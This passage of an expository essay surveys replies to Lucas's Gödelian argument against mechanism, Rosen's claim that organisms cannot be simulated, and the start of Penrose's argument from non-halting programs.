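The fullest early reply to Lucas was a 1967 paper by the Princeton philosopher Paul Benacerraf, *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (reprinted in 2003), which accuses Lucas of using "prove" in two senses. Gödel's theorem shows that a consistent machine, which Benacerraf names Maud, cannot derive her Gödel sentence from her own axioms by her own rules, but Lucas can't derive it from her axioms either. He convinces himself of it by an informal argument, and the theorem does not prevent Maud from being convinced by the same argument, provided she does not count the result as one of her theorems. If machines cannot be convinced of anything, that alone distinguishes them from us, and Gödel's theorem is not needed to establish the difference.

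To get around the ambiguity, Krajewski imagines that the machine has a green light, which comes on whenever the machine presents a statement as true. We can then ask whether the statements marked this way could be exactly the arithmetical statements that people can see to be true, regardless of what the light means to the machine.

David Boyer pointed out in 1983 that any person produces only finitely many statements in a lifetime, and that a machine can print any finite list. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), a lecture he gave in 1990, Lucas agreed that a computer could one day replay his whole life on a screen. "But when I am dead it will be easy to outwit me," he added. He was interested in what a living person could go on to do, which a record of their past doesn't include.

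This is a fair reply, and most of his critics accept some idealisation of this kind. But the idealisation makes the argument harder to support with evidence. Nobody has observed what a person would prove given unlimited time and memory, so any claim about such a person's abilities, including the claim that they never contradict themselves, needs a separate argument.

Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, doubts that there is a single body of statements for the machine to match, because mathematicians have disagreed about what counts as a proof. Gödel reasoned freely about completed infinite collections, while almost all mathematicians from the ancient Greeks to Gauss rejected their use in proofs. Avron concludes that a theorem of pure mathematics cannot, by itself, settle a question that isn't purely mathematical. Benacerraf had similarly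 argued that Gödel's theorem usually refutes a combination of two philosophical claims, and that further argument is needed to show which of them is false.

### Inconsistent minds

Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so the argument does not apply to it.

Lucas replied that our inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". When people notice that they have contradicted themselves, they withdraw one of the two statements. An inconsistent machine would affirm both, along with every other statement. He then considered a machine with a safeguard, such as a rule to reject whichever of two contradictory statements has the longer proof. He objected that such a machine accepts a form of argument on one occasion and refuses it on another merely to avoid a contradiction,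 which we would call special pleading in a person.

These replies deal with contradictions that come to light, but the shortest proof of a contradiction might be longer than anything mathematicians will ever write out. Gottlob Frege did not notice that his logical system was inconsistent until Bertrand Russell told him. Krajewski observes that when the paradoxes of set theory appeared, mathematics carried on smoothly in its normal domains. Lucas also discussed set theory, and answered that if arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent too, we would reformulate it. No doubt we would, but someone can sincerely resolve to remove every contradiction they find and still hold inconsistent beliefs.

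The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* mentions another possibility, that people reason by a "paraconsistent" logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement. That would explain how an inconsistent person could still be selective about what to believe.

By 1990 Lucas had conceded that the Gödelian argument "can avail us nothing" against a deeply hidden inconsistency. He argued instead that mechanists who appeal to such an inconsistency defeat themselves, since they offer reasons for their view while holding that reason is ultimately inconsistent. This seems too strong, because a body of beliefs can contain a contradiction and still include many good arguments that do not depend on it, as nineteenth-century mathematics did.

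### Seeing that the Gödel sentence is true

If instead we are consistent, we may still be unable to know it, or to know that a machine equal to us is consistent. This was Putnam's original objection. Lucas admitted in 1961 that there is no absolute proof of consistency, but he answered that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a proof within the system, and that informal arguments from outside it are respectable. In his later talk, he cited Gentzen's proof, from outside Peano arithmetic, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But nobody supposes that Peano arithmetic matches the whole of human mathematics. To refute mechanism, Lucas would need a consistency proof for a system that contains everything we can prove, including by Gentzen's methods.

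Lucas also thought that self-awareness distinguished minds from machines. A conscious being can reflect on its own performance, he wrote, whereas a machine can take its performance into account only if someone adds a new part, which makes it a different machine. But no new part is necessary. A program can run on its own text, and a formal system can prove facts about itself, though not its own consistency.

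Lucas says that we see the Gödel sentence to be true "standing outside the system". For decades there was a well-known system for which standing outside was no help at all. The American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed it in 1937 and called it New Foundations, or NF. Early set theory had assumed that any condition defines a set. Russell refuted this with the condition "x is not a member of itself", since the set it defines would belong to itself if and only if it did not. Quine's remedy was to allow only *stratified* conditions. A condition is stratified if we can assign whole numbers to its variables so that

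- in every part of the form "x = y", x and y have the same number
- in every part of the form "x is a member of y", the number of y is one more than the number of x.

Russell's condition fails the test, because the number assigned to x would have to be one greater than itself. The condition "x = x" passes, so NF has a set of everything, which the usual set theory, ZFC, does not allow.

NF avoids the known paradoxes, but it might have contained an unknown one. Holmes (2015), in *Quine's "New Foundations" is consistent*, describes how this worry grew after 1954, when Ernst Specker proved that NF refutes the axiom of choice, a standard principle of modern mathematics. In 1969 Ronald Jensen proved the consistency of a variant of NF that allows many different objects without members, but not of NF itself. In 1995 Holmes showed that NF is consistent if and only if a theory he called tangled type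 theory is consistent. He has claimed since 2010 to have a proof that NF is consistent. On his Boise State University page, *NF Consistency Proof*, he admits to "severe problems with seeing how to present it".

In 2020, Krajewski could still give NF as an example of a system not known to be consistent. Wilshaw has since formalised a proof of its consistency in Lean, a program that checks proofs, as she describes in *New Foundations is consistent* (2024). Lean verified the hard part, the construction of a model of tangled type theory, meaning a structure in which all that theory's axioms are true. The step from there to NF is Holmes's much shorter theorem of 1995, which Wilshaw proves on paper. Lean does not check whether the definitions typed into it mean what mathematicians intend, so people had to check those themselves. *What David Teaches Goliath* (2026) credits Holmes and Wilshaw with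 having established the consistency of NF.

From 1937 until this work, any logician could write down the Gödel sentence of NF and prove that it was true if NF was consistent, but nobody knew whether it was true. The intricate construction that settled the question can be carried out in ZFC, so a program that lists the theorems of ZFC will eventually print the statement that NF is consistent. In this case, a suitable machine could prove everything that people could see to be true.

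Lucas took some comfort from his critics' disagreement about where he went wrong. Some say that we may be inconsistent, others that we may be consistent without knowing it. But Krajewski points out that we must be one or the other, and that Lucas's argument fails in both cases.

### A sentence that Lucas cannot assert

C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in a short note, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962). He did not defend mechanism, but thought that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could not settle the question. The note is best known for this sentence:

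> Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula.

Consider the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so he cannot consistently assert it, and it is therefore true. Everyone else can assert it without contradiction. By the reasoning Lucas applies to machines, this would show that other people's minds are different in kind from his.

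The two cases differ somewhat, because a machine's Gödel sentence is about whole numbers and means the same thing whoever asserts it, while Whiteley's sentence is about a particular person and what he can assert. Lucas could fairly say that he had claimed to have no blind spot in arithmetic, and that Whiteley had not found one there. But the example shows how much depends on Lucas looking at the machine from outside, just as Whiteley looks at Lucas. If some formal system does match Lucas, its Gödel sentence is an arithmetical truth he cannot prove, and he can't rule out such a system by pointing to machines he can survey from outside.

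### The contest with the mechanist

Lucas's main defence was that his argument was a game rather than a general proof. The mechanist moves first by specifying a machine supposed to match the mind, and Lucas then finds something that this machine cannot do. The mechanist may modify the machine and try again, and Lucas replies again. The mechanist loses if they cannot produce a machine that withstands Lucas's replies.

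In this setting, Lucas argued, he does not need to prove the machine consistent, because the mechanist must vouch for that. In his 1996 talk, he compared the procedure to the two stages of public examinations at Oxford. The machine fails the first stage if the mechanist can't vouch for its consistency. If the mechanist does vouch for it, Lucas knows that the machine's Gödel sentence is true, and the machine fails the second stage because it cannot produce that sentence.

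An honest mechanist may not know whether the machine is consistent, and no program could supply the answer in every case. A program can list all the *inconsistent* machines. It runs every machine a few steps at a time, works out the consequences of what they print, and lists a machine as soon as it finds a contradiction. If a second program listed exactly the consistent machines, we could decide whether any machine was consistent by running both programs and waiting to see which list it appeared on. But no program can decide consistency, so the second program does not exist. According to Krajewski, the logician Hao Wang first used this fact against Lucas in 1974. A mechanist who could always give a correct warrant would have an ability that no machine has, and Lucas would be assuming what he set out to prove.

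Lucas replied that the lack of a general method for telling whether a system is consistent means only that we cannot *always* tell, and that we often can. This is true, but his argument then works only against machines that someone has certified as consistent, and a machine equal to the human mind might not be among them. If nobody could certify such a machine, that would not be evidence that it differs from us.

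Lucas also asked the mechanist whether the machine would prove its own Gödel sentence, and once suggested putting this question to the Devil, whom Benacerraf had jokingly cast as the mechanist. If the answer is yes, the machine is inconsistent. If it is no, there is a statement that the machine does not prove, so the machine is consistent and the sentence is true. But a machine fails to prove its Gödel sentence exactly when it is consistent, so a mechanist who could not say whether the machine is consistent cannot answer this question either.

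In 1979 the American philosopher David Lewis raised the further difficulty that what a person or machine will say depends on what others have told them. In the contest, Lucas relies on the mechanist's word that the machine is consistent, but the machine has not been told this. If we add the same information to its axioms, it then derives its original Gödel sentence. A fair comparison would give the information to both or to neither.

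### A machine, but which one?

Benacerraf went on to ask what Gödel's theorems do establish if we make Lucas's assumptions explicit. Let S be everything that Benacerraf can prove, together with whatever follows from it by ordinary logic. Suppose there is a program W for which three things hold:

- Benacerraf can prove that W's output includes basic arithmetic.
- Benacerraf can prove that everything W prints belongs to S.
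- W prints everything in S.

Only true statements can be proved, in the sense of "prove" that Lucas needs, so Benacerraf can prove that S is consistent. From the first two suppositions and W's program, he can then prove Con(W), so Con(W) is in S. By the third supposition W prints Con(W), so W is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. But W prints only members of S, which is consistent, so W cannot be inconsistent.

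The three suppositions therefore can't all be true. Lucas concludes that no program prints everything he can prove. But such a program may exist, and he may be unable to prove that its output stays within what he can prove. Benacerraf concluded that if he is a Turing machine, his "very nature" bars him from obeying the instruction to know himself.

Lucas's argument depends heavily on how the machine is specified. If it is a sealed box that prints theorems, an observer cannot work out the program from the output, and without the program nobody can construct the Gödel sentence. Lucas called this objection evasive and asked why anyone should believe that the box contains a machine if nobody may look inside. He added in 1996 that if he were a machine, he would have to be a particular one, and that it must be possible in principle to find out which. If the program were enormous, other mathematicians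 and computers could help him to read it.

Help of this kind might produce the Gödel sentence, but it would not show that the sentence is true, because someone can have the complete text of a program without knowing whether its output will ever contain a contradiction. Mechanism is also a meaningful claim before anyone names the machine, just as a doctor can have good evidence that a patient was poisoned before anyone identifies the poison.

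Krajewski illustrates the possibility with a story about robots on the Moon. People build the first ones and know exactly how they work. The robots reproduce with random changes and evolve for many generations, until one appears, named Luke, who has the same mathematical abilities as Lucas. Nobody doubts that Luke is a machine, but his program is too intricate for anyone to understand, and neither he nor Lucas can prove that they are equivalent. Both can say that if Luke is consistent, Luke's Gödel sentence is true, and Luke may well want to prove that he is superior to Lucas.

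### Adding Gödel sentences without end

Writing down a system's Gödel sentence takes no insight. It is a routine calculation on the text of the system, and a short program can do it. So why not build that program into the machine? Starting from PA, the machine could produce this sequence:

- PA₀ is PA.
- PA₁ is PA₀ with Con(PA₀) as a new axiom.
- PA₂ is PA₁ with Con(PA₁) as a new axiom, and so on.

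Each system proves the Gödel sentence of the one before. Lucas foresaw this reply and called the added routine a "Gödelizing operator". He answered, correctly, that a machine containing this operator is a new machine with its own Gödel sentence. Combining all the systems in the sequence gives another formal system, PA_ω, which does not prove Con(PA_ω). Adding that statement gives PA_ω+1, and the process continues.

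The symbol ω stands for the first *ordinal* after all the whole numbers. Ordinals extend counting beyond the end of an infinite sequence, so ω is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω + ω, and much further on ω × ω. Most steps add one consistency statement to the previous system. A stage such as ω has no system immediately before it, so someone has to supply a program that lists all the earlier stages. Writing this program is easy for ω but becomes harder for larger ordinals. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene proved that no single program can list names for all the ordinals that such programs can describe.

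The statistician I. J. Good concluded in the late 1960s that Gödel's theorem was a red herring, and that Lucas was really claiming to be better than any machine at naming ordinals. Douglas Hofstadter added in 1979 that any human being would eventually run out of names too. Lucas replied that Hofstadter was assuming the point at issue, that minds have the limits of machines. He also argued that only the mechanist needs names for the difficult stages, since Lucas himself just has to take the easy next step after whatever the mechanist offers.

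The next step is easy enough for a program to take. It is harder to know that the starting system is consistent, and extending the sequence through the ordinals obscures this difficulty without removing it. Turing studied such sequences in 1939 and proved that for every true statement of the form "every whole number passes this test", where a computer can carry out the test for each number, some version of the sequence proves the statement by stage ω + 1. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that if each stage adds a stronger principle than consistency, some version proves every truth of arithmetic. These results might seem to show that continuing the sequence far enough would overcome incompleteness.

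The phrase "some version" leaves out which program lists the earlier stages, and that choice matters. For example, a program meant to list PA₀, PA₁, PA₂ and so on could test Goldbach's conjecture on a few more even numbers before listing each stage. As long as every number passes, it continues normally. If it ever finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes, it lists the stage that comes after the one it is defining. The combined system would then contain a statement of its own consistency as an axiom, so by the second theorem it would be inconsistent. PA can prove all this, and therefore that Goldbach's conjecture is true if the combined system is consistent. At stage ω + 1 we add the statement that the combined system is consistent, and the conjecture follows in a few lines.

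If the conjecture is true, the program lists exactly PA₀, PA₁, PA₂ and so on, and the proof is sound. But we can't know that it lists only those systems unless we already know that the conjecture is true. The sequence reaches every such truth only because someone can build the truth into the description of a stage. The philosopher of mathematics Stewart Shapiro examined these results in detail and concluded that they support neither the mechanist nor Lucas.

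Lewis had made a related point against Lucas in 1969. He defined "Lucas arithmetic" as everything one can reach from PA by repeatedly adding consistency statements for what one has already established. All its theorems are true, and no machine produces exactly those theorems. If Lucas could verify every one of them, he would not be a machine, but he had given no reason to think that he could. To check a theorem, he might have to establish that some program never prints a falsehood, and he had described no general way of doing that.

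### Answering every consistent machine leads to contradiction

Judson Webb, a historian and philosopher of logic, posed a dilemma for anti-mechanists in 1980. If Lucas has a definite method for defeating any machine, a machine can carry out the same method. If he does not, it is unclear why anyone should believe that he will always succeed. Lucas responded by distinguishing the exact argument against a particular machine, which a program could carry out, from a general style of arguing, which has no complete specification. He thought that an intelligent person can still get "the hang of" this style and be reasonably confident of adapting it to new cases.

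Krajewski proves that the definite method does worse than Webb's dilemma suggests. It makes its user inconsistent. List all Turing machines as M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and let R(n) be the anti-mechanist's response to machine Mₙ. Krajewski requires very little of these responses:

- A program can work out R(n) from n, though it may run forever on some machines and give no response.
- There is a response to every consistent machine.
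- If Mₙ is consistent, R(n) is an arithmetical statement that Mₙ does not prove.

R(n) need not be a Gödel sentence, and it need not even be true. Krajewski's theorem is that the responses, taken together, are inconsistent.

Suppose that the anti-mechanist's responses are consistent. A program can work them out, so some machine M_k proves exactly those statements. M_k is then consistent, so the anti-mechanist has a response to it, R(k), which M_k does not prove. But R(k) is one of the responses, and M_k proves all of them. This is a contradiction, so the responses are inconsistent.

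We can see how this happens when the responses are Gödel sentences. The anti-mechanist cannot respond to all the consistent machines and no others, because the program that works out his responses would then list exactly those machines, and no program can do that. So he must sometimes give the Gödel sentence of an inconsistent machine. That sentence is false, because an inconsistent machine proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence. The machine's proof is finite and can be checked, so elementary arithmetic refutes the sentence. Anyone who asserts the sentence and accepts elementary arithmetic therefore contradicts himself. The theorem doesn't identify the machine on which this happens, and the anti-mechanist might not come across it for many years.

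Some readers object to the requirement that a program can work out the responses, because if people are not machines, their responses need not follow a program. Krajewski answers that the method Lucas actually describes does follow one, which takes the machine's program and constructs its Gödel sentence. Someone could drop the requirement and rely instead on an unspecified ability to respond correctly. People may have such an ability, and Krajewski acknowledges that his theorem does not show that the mind is a machine. But anyone who relies on this ability has assumed from the start that the mind can do something no machine can, and Gödel's theorem no longer has any part in the argument.

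## Robert Rosen's argument that organisms cannot be simulated, 1959–1991

In 1959, the year Lucas read his paper in Oxford, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen published a paper arguing that the idea of a self-reproducing machine contains a logical paradox. Over the next three decades he developed a much broader claim. *Life Itself* (1991) argues that no machine can have the organisation that makes something an organism, and that no computer program can capture everything about an organism.

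Rosen studied under Nicolas Rashevsky, who founded a school of mathematical biology at the University of Chicago. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Rashevsky wanted biologists to set aside what organisms are made of and study how their parts depend on one another. Rosen took up this programme. An organism's parts seem to depend on one another in a circle, and he came to think that machines could not contain such circles.

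### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

A machine that builds a copy of itself seems to need a complete plan of itself. If the plan is part of the machine, it has to include a plan of the plan, then a plan of that, and so on without end. The mathematician John von Neumann found a way round this in the late 1940s and outlined it in his lecture *The general and logical theory of automata*. His machine has four parts:

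- a constructor, which can build any machine from a store of elementary parts, given a description of that machine
- a copier, which duplicates any description
- a controller, which runs the constructor and the copier, and puts the duplicate description into the new machine
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The description does not include itself, so there is no regress. The constructor follows the description to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then copies the description symbol by symbol, without interpreting it. Once the new machine has this copy, it is complete and can reproduce.

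The same trick works in software. This Python program prints its own text:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The string `s` is a pattern for the whole program, with a gap, `%r`, where the string itself belongs. The last line fills the gap with `s`, so the program uses `s` both as a pattern to follow and as text to copy. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

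Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, describes two versions of the machine: a kinematic one that assembles physical parts, and a cellular one that runs on a grid, like Conway's later Game of Life but with 29 states per cell instead of two. The machine could evolve. If its description includes an extra device, its offspring will build that device too, and they will inherit any copying error in that part of the description. Living cells also use their DNA in two ways, as instructions for making proteins and as a text to copy before they divide.

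### The paradox of 1959

Rosen identified a self-reproducing machine with the mathematical function that describes its behaviour. The function f takes raw materials a as its input and gives a machine as its output. If the machine reproduces itself, then

f(a) = f,

so f is one of its own outputs. This looks circular, because we normally specify the possible outputs of a function before we define the function. Rosen concluded, in words that Löfgren (1968), in *An Axiomatic Explanation of Complete Self-Reproduction*, quotes, that "the very notion of such automata appears to contain an internal inconsistency".

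Whether there is an inconsistency depends on the axioms of set theory. Set theorists usually treat a function as a set of pairs, each containing an input and its output. If f(a) = f, then the pair (a, f) belongs to f. This pair is usually defined as the set {{a}, {a, f}}, so f belongs to {a, f}, which belongs to the pair, which belongs to f. The usual set theory, ZFC, includes the axiom of restriction, which rules out such circles of membership, so in ZFC no function is one of its own outputs.

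Löfgren pointed out that the other axioms neither prove nor refute the axiom of restriction. Without it, functions of this kind need not cause a contradiction. He showed that if New Foundations is consistent, it remains consistent with an added axiom stating that a particularly simple kind exists, a set whose only member is itself. Holmes and Wilshaw have since established that New Foundations is consistent. Rosen's claim is therefore correct only for theories that include the axiom of restriction.

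Von Neumann's machine produces another machine of the same design, so it does not satisfy f(a) = f. Similarly, the Python program prints a text, not a mathematical function. Löfgren distinguishes this kind of reproduction from Rosen's "complete" self-reproduction, and says it is what biologists usually mean when they say a cell reproduces. He adds that a theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows that this kind involves no logical difficulty.

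The paradox has persisted despite this reply. Rosen still cited it in 1993, and Rubin and colleagues still credit him with demonstrating that von Neumann's machine is a logically inconsistent model of living things. They also report his more reasonable complaint that von Neumann conflated a universal computer, which transforms symbols, with a universal constructor, which assembles matter. The existence of universal computers does not by itself show that anyone could build a universal constructor. But whether anyone could build one is a question about physics and engineering, and does not make the design inconsistent.

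### Metabolism, repair and replication

In 1958 Rosen published his own model of an organism, which he called a metabolism-repair system, or (M,R)-system. Siekmann (2017), in *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity*, builds the simplest (M,R)-system from three functions.

Metabolism turns materials into products. If A is the set of materials and B the set of products, metabolism is a function f from A to B. In a cell, f stands for an enzyme, a molecule that drives a chemical reaction and comes out of it unchanged.

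Enzymes eventually break down, so something has to make new ones. Rosen called this repair, although replacement would be a better word. H(A, B) is the set of metabolisms possible for the organism. The repair function Φ takes a product b and gives a metabolism f, so Φ(b) = f.

But whatever carries out Φ breaks down too. A third function, β, could make a new Φ from f. Rosen called this replication, although it replaces only the repair function and does not produce a second organism. The three functions are:

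- f : A → B
- Φ : B → H(A, B)
- β : H(A, B) → H(B, H(A, B))

Here H(B, H(A, B)) is the set of possible repair functions. Something has to make β, and whatever makes β needs a maker too. To stop this regress, Rosen argued that the organism needs no extra component for β, because a product of metabolism can serve as β.

His argument uses an *evaluation map*. Choose a product b. Each possible repair function Φ turns b into some metabolism, Φ(b). The evaluation map for b takes Φ to that result:

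ε_b(Φ) = Φ(b).

Suppose that this map is invertible, which means that each metabolism in H(A, B) comes from exactly one of the possible repair functions. Given the metabolism f, the inverse map then returns the one repair function that makes f from b. This is what β has to do, so we can set β equal to the inverse of ε_b. The choice of b determines β, and Rosen treated b itself as the thing that carries out replication.

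The existence of metabolism and repair does not guarantee that the evaluation map is invertible, so Rosen needed some restriction on which repair functions are possible. Suppose there are two products and two possible metabolisms, f₁ and f₂. Each product could lead to either metabolism, so there are four conceivable repair functions. Two of them turn the product b into f₁, and the other two turn it into f₂. If all four are possible for the organism, knowing that b led to f₁ does not tell us which repair function was at work, and the evaluation map has no inverse. The map is invertible only if the organism's chemistry allows exactly one repair function from each pair.

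Siekmann argues that the evaluation map is unnecessary because one can choose any function β that turns f into Φ and let b be its label. But labelling a function this way does not make the molecule b capable of producing anything. The inverse of the evaluation map has the same weakness, since it shows that b determines a suitable function but not that b physically performs it. Siekmann therefore treats the closed loop as a hypothesis about organisms, to be tested in particular cases, rather than a consequence of Rosen's construction.

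### Closure to efficient causation

If the construction works, the three functions produce one another in a circle. Metabolism f produces b, which carries out replication. Replication produces the repair function Φ, and Φ produces f.

Rosen described this circle in terms borrowed from Aristotle. The *material cause* of a thing is what goes into it, and its *efficient cause* is what makes it. When metabolism turns a into b, a is the material cause of b and f is the efficient cause. An organism takes in its materials from outside, but Rosen held that it contains the efficient cause of each of its efficient causes. He called this property closure to efficient causation, and in *Life Itself* he defined an organism as a material system with this property.

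A cell's enzymes illustrate the idea. The enzyme hexokinase catalyses the first step in breaking down glucose for energy. Ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, assemble hexokinase from amino acids, following an RNA copy of a gene. Another enzyme, RNA polymerase, makes that copy, and polymerases also make the RNA that forms much of the ribosomes. Ribosomes in turn assemble the polymerases. We can keep asking what makes each molecule, and the answer is always something else in the cell. Glucose and amino acids may come from outside, but the cell makes the catalysts that work on them.

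A cell that is closed in this sense still inherits its first ribosomes and polymerases from its parent, and then uses them to replace the ones that break down. Closure also differs from feedback. A thermostat and a heater influence each other in a loop, but neither makes the other, since a factory made both. According to Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, it is uncontroversial that an organism must make its own catalysts. The dispute is about Rosen's further claim that nothing with this property is a machine.

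### The proof in *Life Itself*

Rosen's proof is long and in places obscure. *In defense of mechanism* (Wells, 2006), a critical study, summarises it in eighteen propositions. The proof starts from Rosen's idea of a model, a formal system whose inferences correspond to the causes in a natural system. Equations of planetary motion, for example, let an astronomer infer where gravity will have taken a planet by next month. A model is *simulable* if a program can carry out its inferences.

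Rosen then defined a mechanism as a natural system whose models are all simulable. He defined a machine as a mechanism with at least one model that is already a mathematical machine, such as a Turing machine. The thesis about minds that Lucas attacked, also called mechanism, is unrelated.

He next argued that every mechanism, in his sense, has a single largest model. Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, explain his models in terms of measurement. A measurement groups together the possible states of a system that give the same reading. A finer measurement splits these groups further, and the largest model separates every pair of states that any measurement can separate. In Rosen's words, it "contains everything knowable" about the system. He reasoned that without a largest model there would be an endless series of finer and finer models, each with its own finite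 program, which he thought impossible. Wells objects that there are infinitely many finite programs, just as there are infinitely many whole numbers.

Rosen also argued that a mechanism has a finite number of smallest models, and that its largest model is all of them combined. Taking such a system apart is then the exact reverse of assembling it, and nothing is lost either way. A clock comes close to this, because someone who knows each wheel and spring and how they fit together understands the whole clock.

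The last part of the proof concerns hardware and software. When a machine's component turns inputs into outputs, Rosen counted the component as hardware and the inputs and outputs as software. Hardware acts as an efficient cause, and software supplies the material. Rosen held that software can never produce hardware, so only another piece of hardware can produce a component. The argument then goes as follows:

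1. Suppose that a mechanism contains a component that nothing in it produces.
2. To account for this component, we add another one that produces it. The enlarged system has more states than the original.
3. Nothing in the enlarged system produces the new component, so we have to add a further one, and so on. Only an infinite series of additions would account for every component.
4. A mechanism has a finite largest model, so the additions must stop. When they do, something still lacks a producer.
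5. We might instead give an existing component the additional job of producing the one that lacks a producer. Rosen argued that this means dividing the component's states between its two jobs, and that the divisions would also have to continue without end. But a mechanism has only finitely many smallest models, so they cannot.

Rosen concluded that "there can be no closed path of efficient causation in a mechanism". Organisms do contain such paths, so they are not mechanisms in his sense, which means that each has at least one model that cannot be simulated.

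The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. In the (M,R)-system, the regress stops because the product b also carries out replication. If a component of a machine could have a second function, the machine's regress could stop in the same way. Rosen ruled this out by separating hardware strictly from software and by assuming that a machine divides neatly into parts. Wells rejects these premises, as do Chu and Ho, and other researchers have since written programs that implement (M,R)-systems.

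Even a successful proof would show only that some model of an organism cannot be simulated, which is a weaker claim than that organisms cannot be simulated. Any number of other models could still be simulable. Rosen accepted that programs can represent particular aspects of an organism, but he denied, in a passage that Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) quote, that any "collection of separate models" could capture the organism itself. His conclusion does not obviously prevent one of the simulable models from giving the organism's successive states to a stated accuracy.

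### Where Gödel comes in

Rosen used Gödel's theorem as an example of how a subject can be too rich for rules that manipulate symbols, though none of the eighteen propositions in Wells's summary uses it. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert had hoped to secure mathematics by turning it into a game with symbols that could be played without knowing what they meant. Gödel's theorems ended that hope. Two years after *Life Itself*, in *Drawing the Boundary Between Subject and Object*, Rosen called formal systems "infinitely feeble" compared with the mathematics they were supposed to replace. He thought machines were feeble compared with organisms in the same way. In his comparison, an organism corresponds to number theory, a machine to a formal system, and a closed loop of causes to a statement that refers to itself.

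Rosen summarised the comparison in a sentence that *Honors Module*, a university course guide to his work, repeats: "contemporary physics is to biology as Number Theory is to a formalization of it". Taken literally, this reverses one of the pairs, since Rosen thought biology was richer than physics.

Rosen linked formal systems to physical ones through the idea of an *impredicative* definition, which defines a thing by referring to a collection that includes it. For example, we can define the square root of 2 as the smallest of the numbers that are at least as large as every fraction whose square is less than 2. The square root of 2 is itself one of those numbers. He held that formal systems cannot contain impredicative loops, that closed loops of causes are their physical equivalent, and that machines therefore cannot contain closed loops of causes.

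The claim about formal systems is false, because second-order arithmetic is a formal system that permits impredicative definitions. Rosen also wrote that Gödel had shown that self-referring statements "fall outside" a formalisation. As Wells points out, Gödel showed the opposite. He constructed his sentence in the system's own language, but the system cannot prove it. So the theorem gives no reason to think that a machine cannot contain loops.

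The comparison is an analogy, and Rosen did not derive his conclusion about organisms from Gödel's theorem. A derivation would have to show that something about an organism's behaviour depends on a question that no program can answer. Even that might not rule out simulation, since a few lines of code can compute each step of the Game of Life correctly, although no program can decide the fate of every pattern. Rubin and colleagues are sympathetic to Rosen, but they say that the transition from the problems of logic to those of biology "is not deductive". By calling closure non-computable, they mean that no algorithm fully describes how an organism produces the conditions of its own existence, not that living things cannot be simulated.

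Rosen did, however, use unformalisability as a premise in his argument about minds. In a 1993 paper, he argued that if science is to treat an observer as a physical object, the causes in the observer's brain must match the inferences in the observer's mind. He thought the mind can do mathematics that no formal system captures, so the brain cannot be a mechanism in his sense. This argument has the same gap as Lucas's, because Gödel's theorem alone does not show that the mind exceeds every formal system.

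### What Rosen did not claim

Rosen wanted a broader science in which mechanisms, in his sense, would remain as a special case, as fractions did when mathematicians accepted irrational numbers. He did not think that organisms break the laws of physics or contain a special living substance, and he rejected the assumption that anyone who denies that organisms are machines must be a vitalist. In the commentary *R-Theory*, Kineman, a follower of Rosen, likewise reads him as saying that Western science has been limited, but not generally wrong.

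Rosen wanted to bring back a modest form of Aristotle's *final cause*, which explains a thing by what it is for. He took this to mean describing a component by what it brings about as well as by what brought it about. In a closed loop, whatever an enzyme helps to produce eventually helps to produce the enzyme, so its effects are also among its causes. This involves no purpose or foresight. Rosen defined life by its organisation and not by any particular material, so his definition allows for an artificial organism, provided that it is not a machine in his sense.

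In the 1993 paper, Rosen took up an objection that people often put to him. It holds that a body contains a finite number of particles, each of which behaves mechanically, so describing them one by one would describe the whole body, which must therefore be mechanical too. Rosen answered that the process of assembling the particles would itself be complex, meaning that it would contain closed loops of causes. He added that the procedure would erase the boundary between the observer and the observed, which any scientific description needs to draw somewhere.

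This does not meet the objection. Whether mechanical particles can be assembled into something non-mechanical is the point at issue, and a computer can calculate the movements of a body's particles without including the scientist who runs it in the calculation. If the laws governing the particles allow a computer to calculate their movements to any accuracy we choose, it could in principle calculate the successive states of a living cell. Rosen could still reply that the calculation would not show which parts of the cell make which others. He wrote in *Life Itself* that "one can learn nothing about entailment by looking at a simulation", where entailment means what produces what. Wells observes that engineers who simulate the flow of air over a wing to find out what causes drag would disagree. Even if Rosen were right, a computer could still run the simulation, though there would be a limit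 on what we could learn from it.

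## Penrose's arguments from mathematics to brain physics, since 1989

Roger Penrose learned Gödel's theorem as a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952–53, in a logic course he attended out of general interest. Until then he had more or less believed that the mind is a computer, and Penrose (1996) recalls that the theorem changed his mind. He argued against that belief in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and, at much greater length, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Both books go beyond Lucas by drawing a conclusion about the physics of the brain. Penrose takes the mind to depend on the brain, so if mathematicians can do what no computer can, the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate.

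### Programs that never halt

Penrose's 1989 argument starts from Turing's work on what programs cannot decide, rather than from Gödel sentences as Lucas's did. *Shadows of the Mind* states the argument precisely, and Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, accepts that formulation as a correct version of the incompleteness theorem.

Suppose that mathematicians use a procedure A to find out which programs run forever. Number all the programs, and let C_q(n) be program q running on the input n. We give A the numbers q and n. If A establishes that C_q(n) never halts, A itself halts as a signal. Otherwise A keeps running. A is sound if it never gives this signal in error. The argument then goes as follows:

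1. If we always give A the same number twice, A(n, n) depends only on n, so it is one of the programs on the list. Call its number k. A(n, n) and C_k(n) are then the same computation for every n.
2. In particular, A(k, k) and C_k(k) are the same computation.
3. If this computation halted, A would be signalling that C_k(k) never halts, which would be an error. A is sound, so the computation does not halt.
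4. C_k(k) therefore runs forever, and A never signals this.

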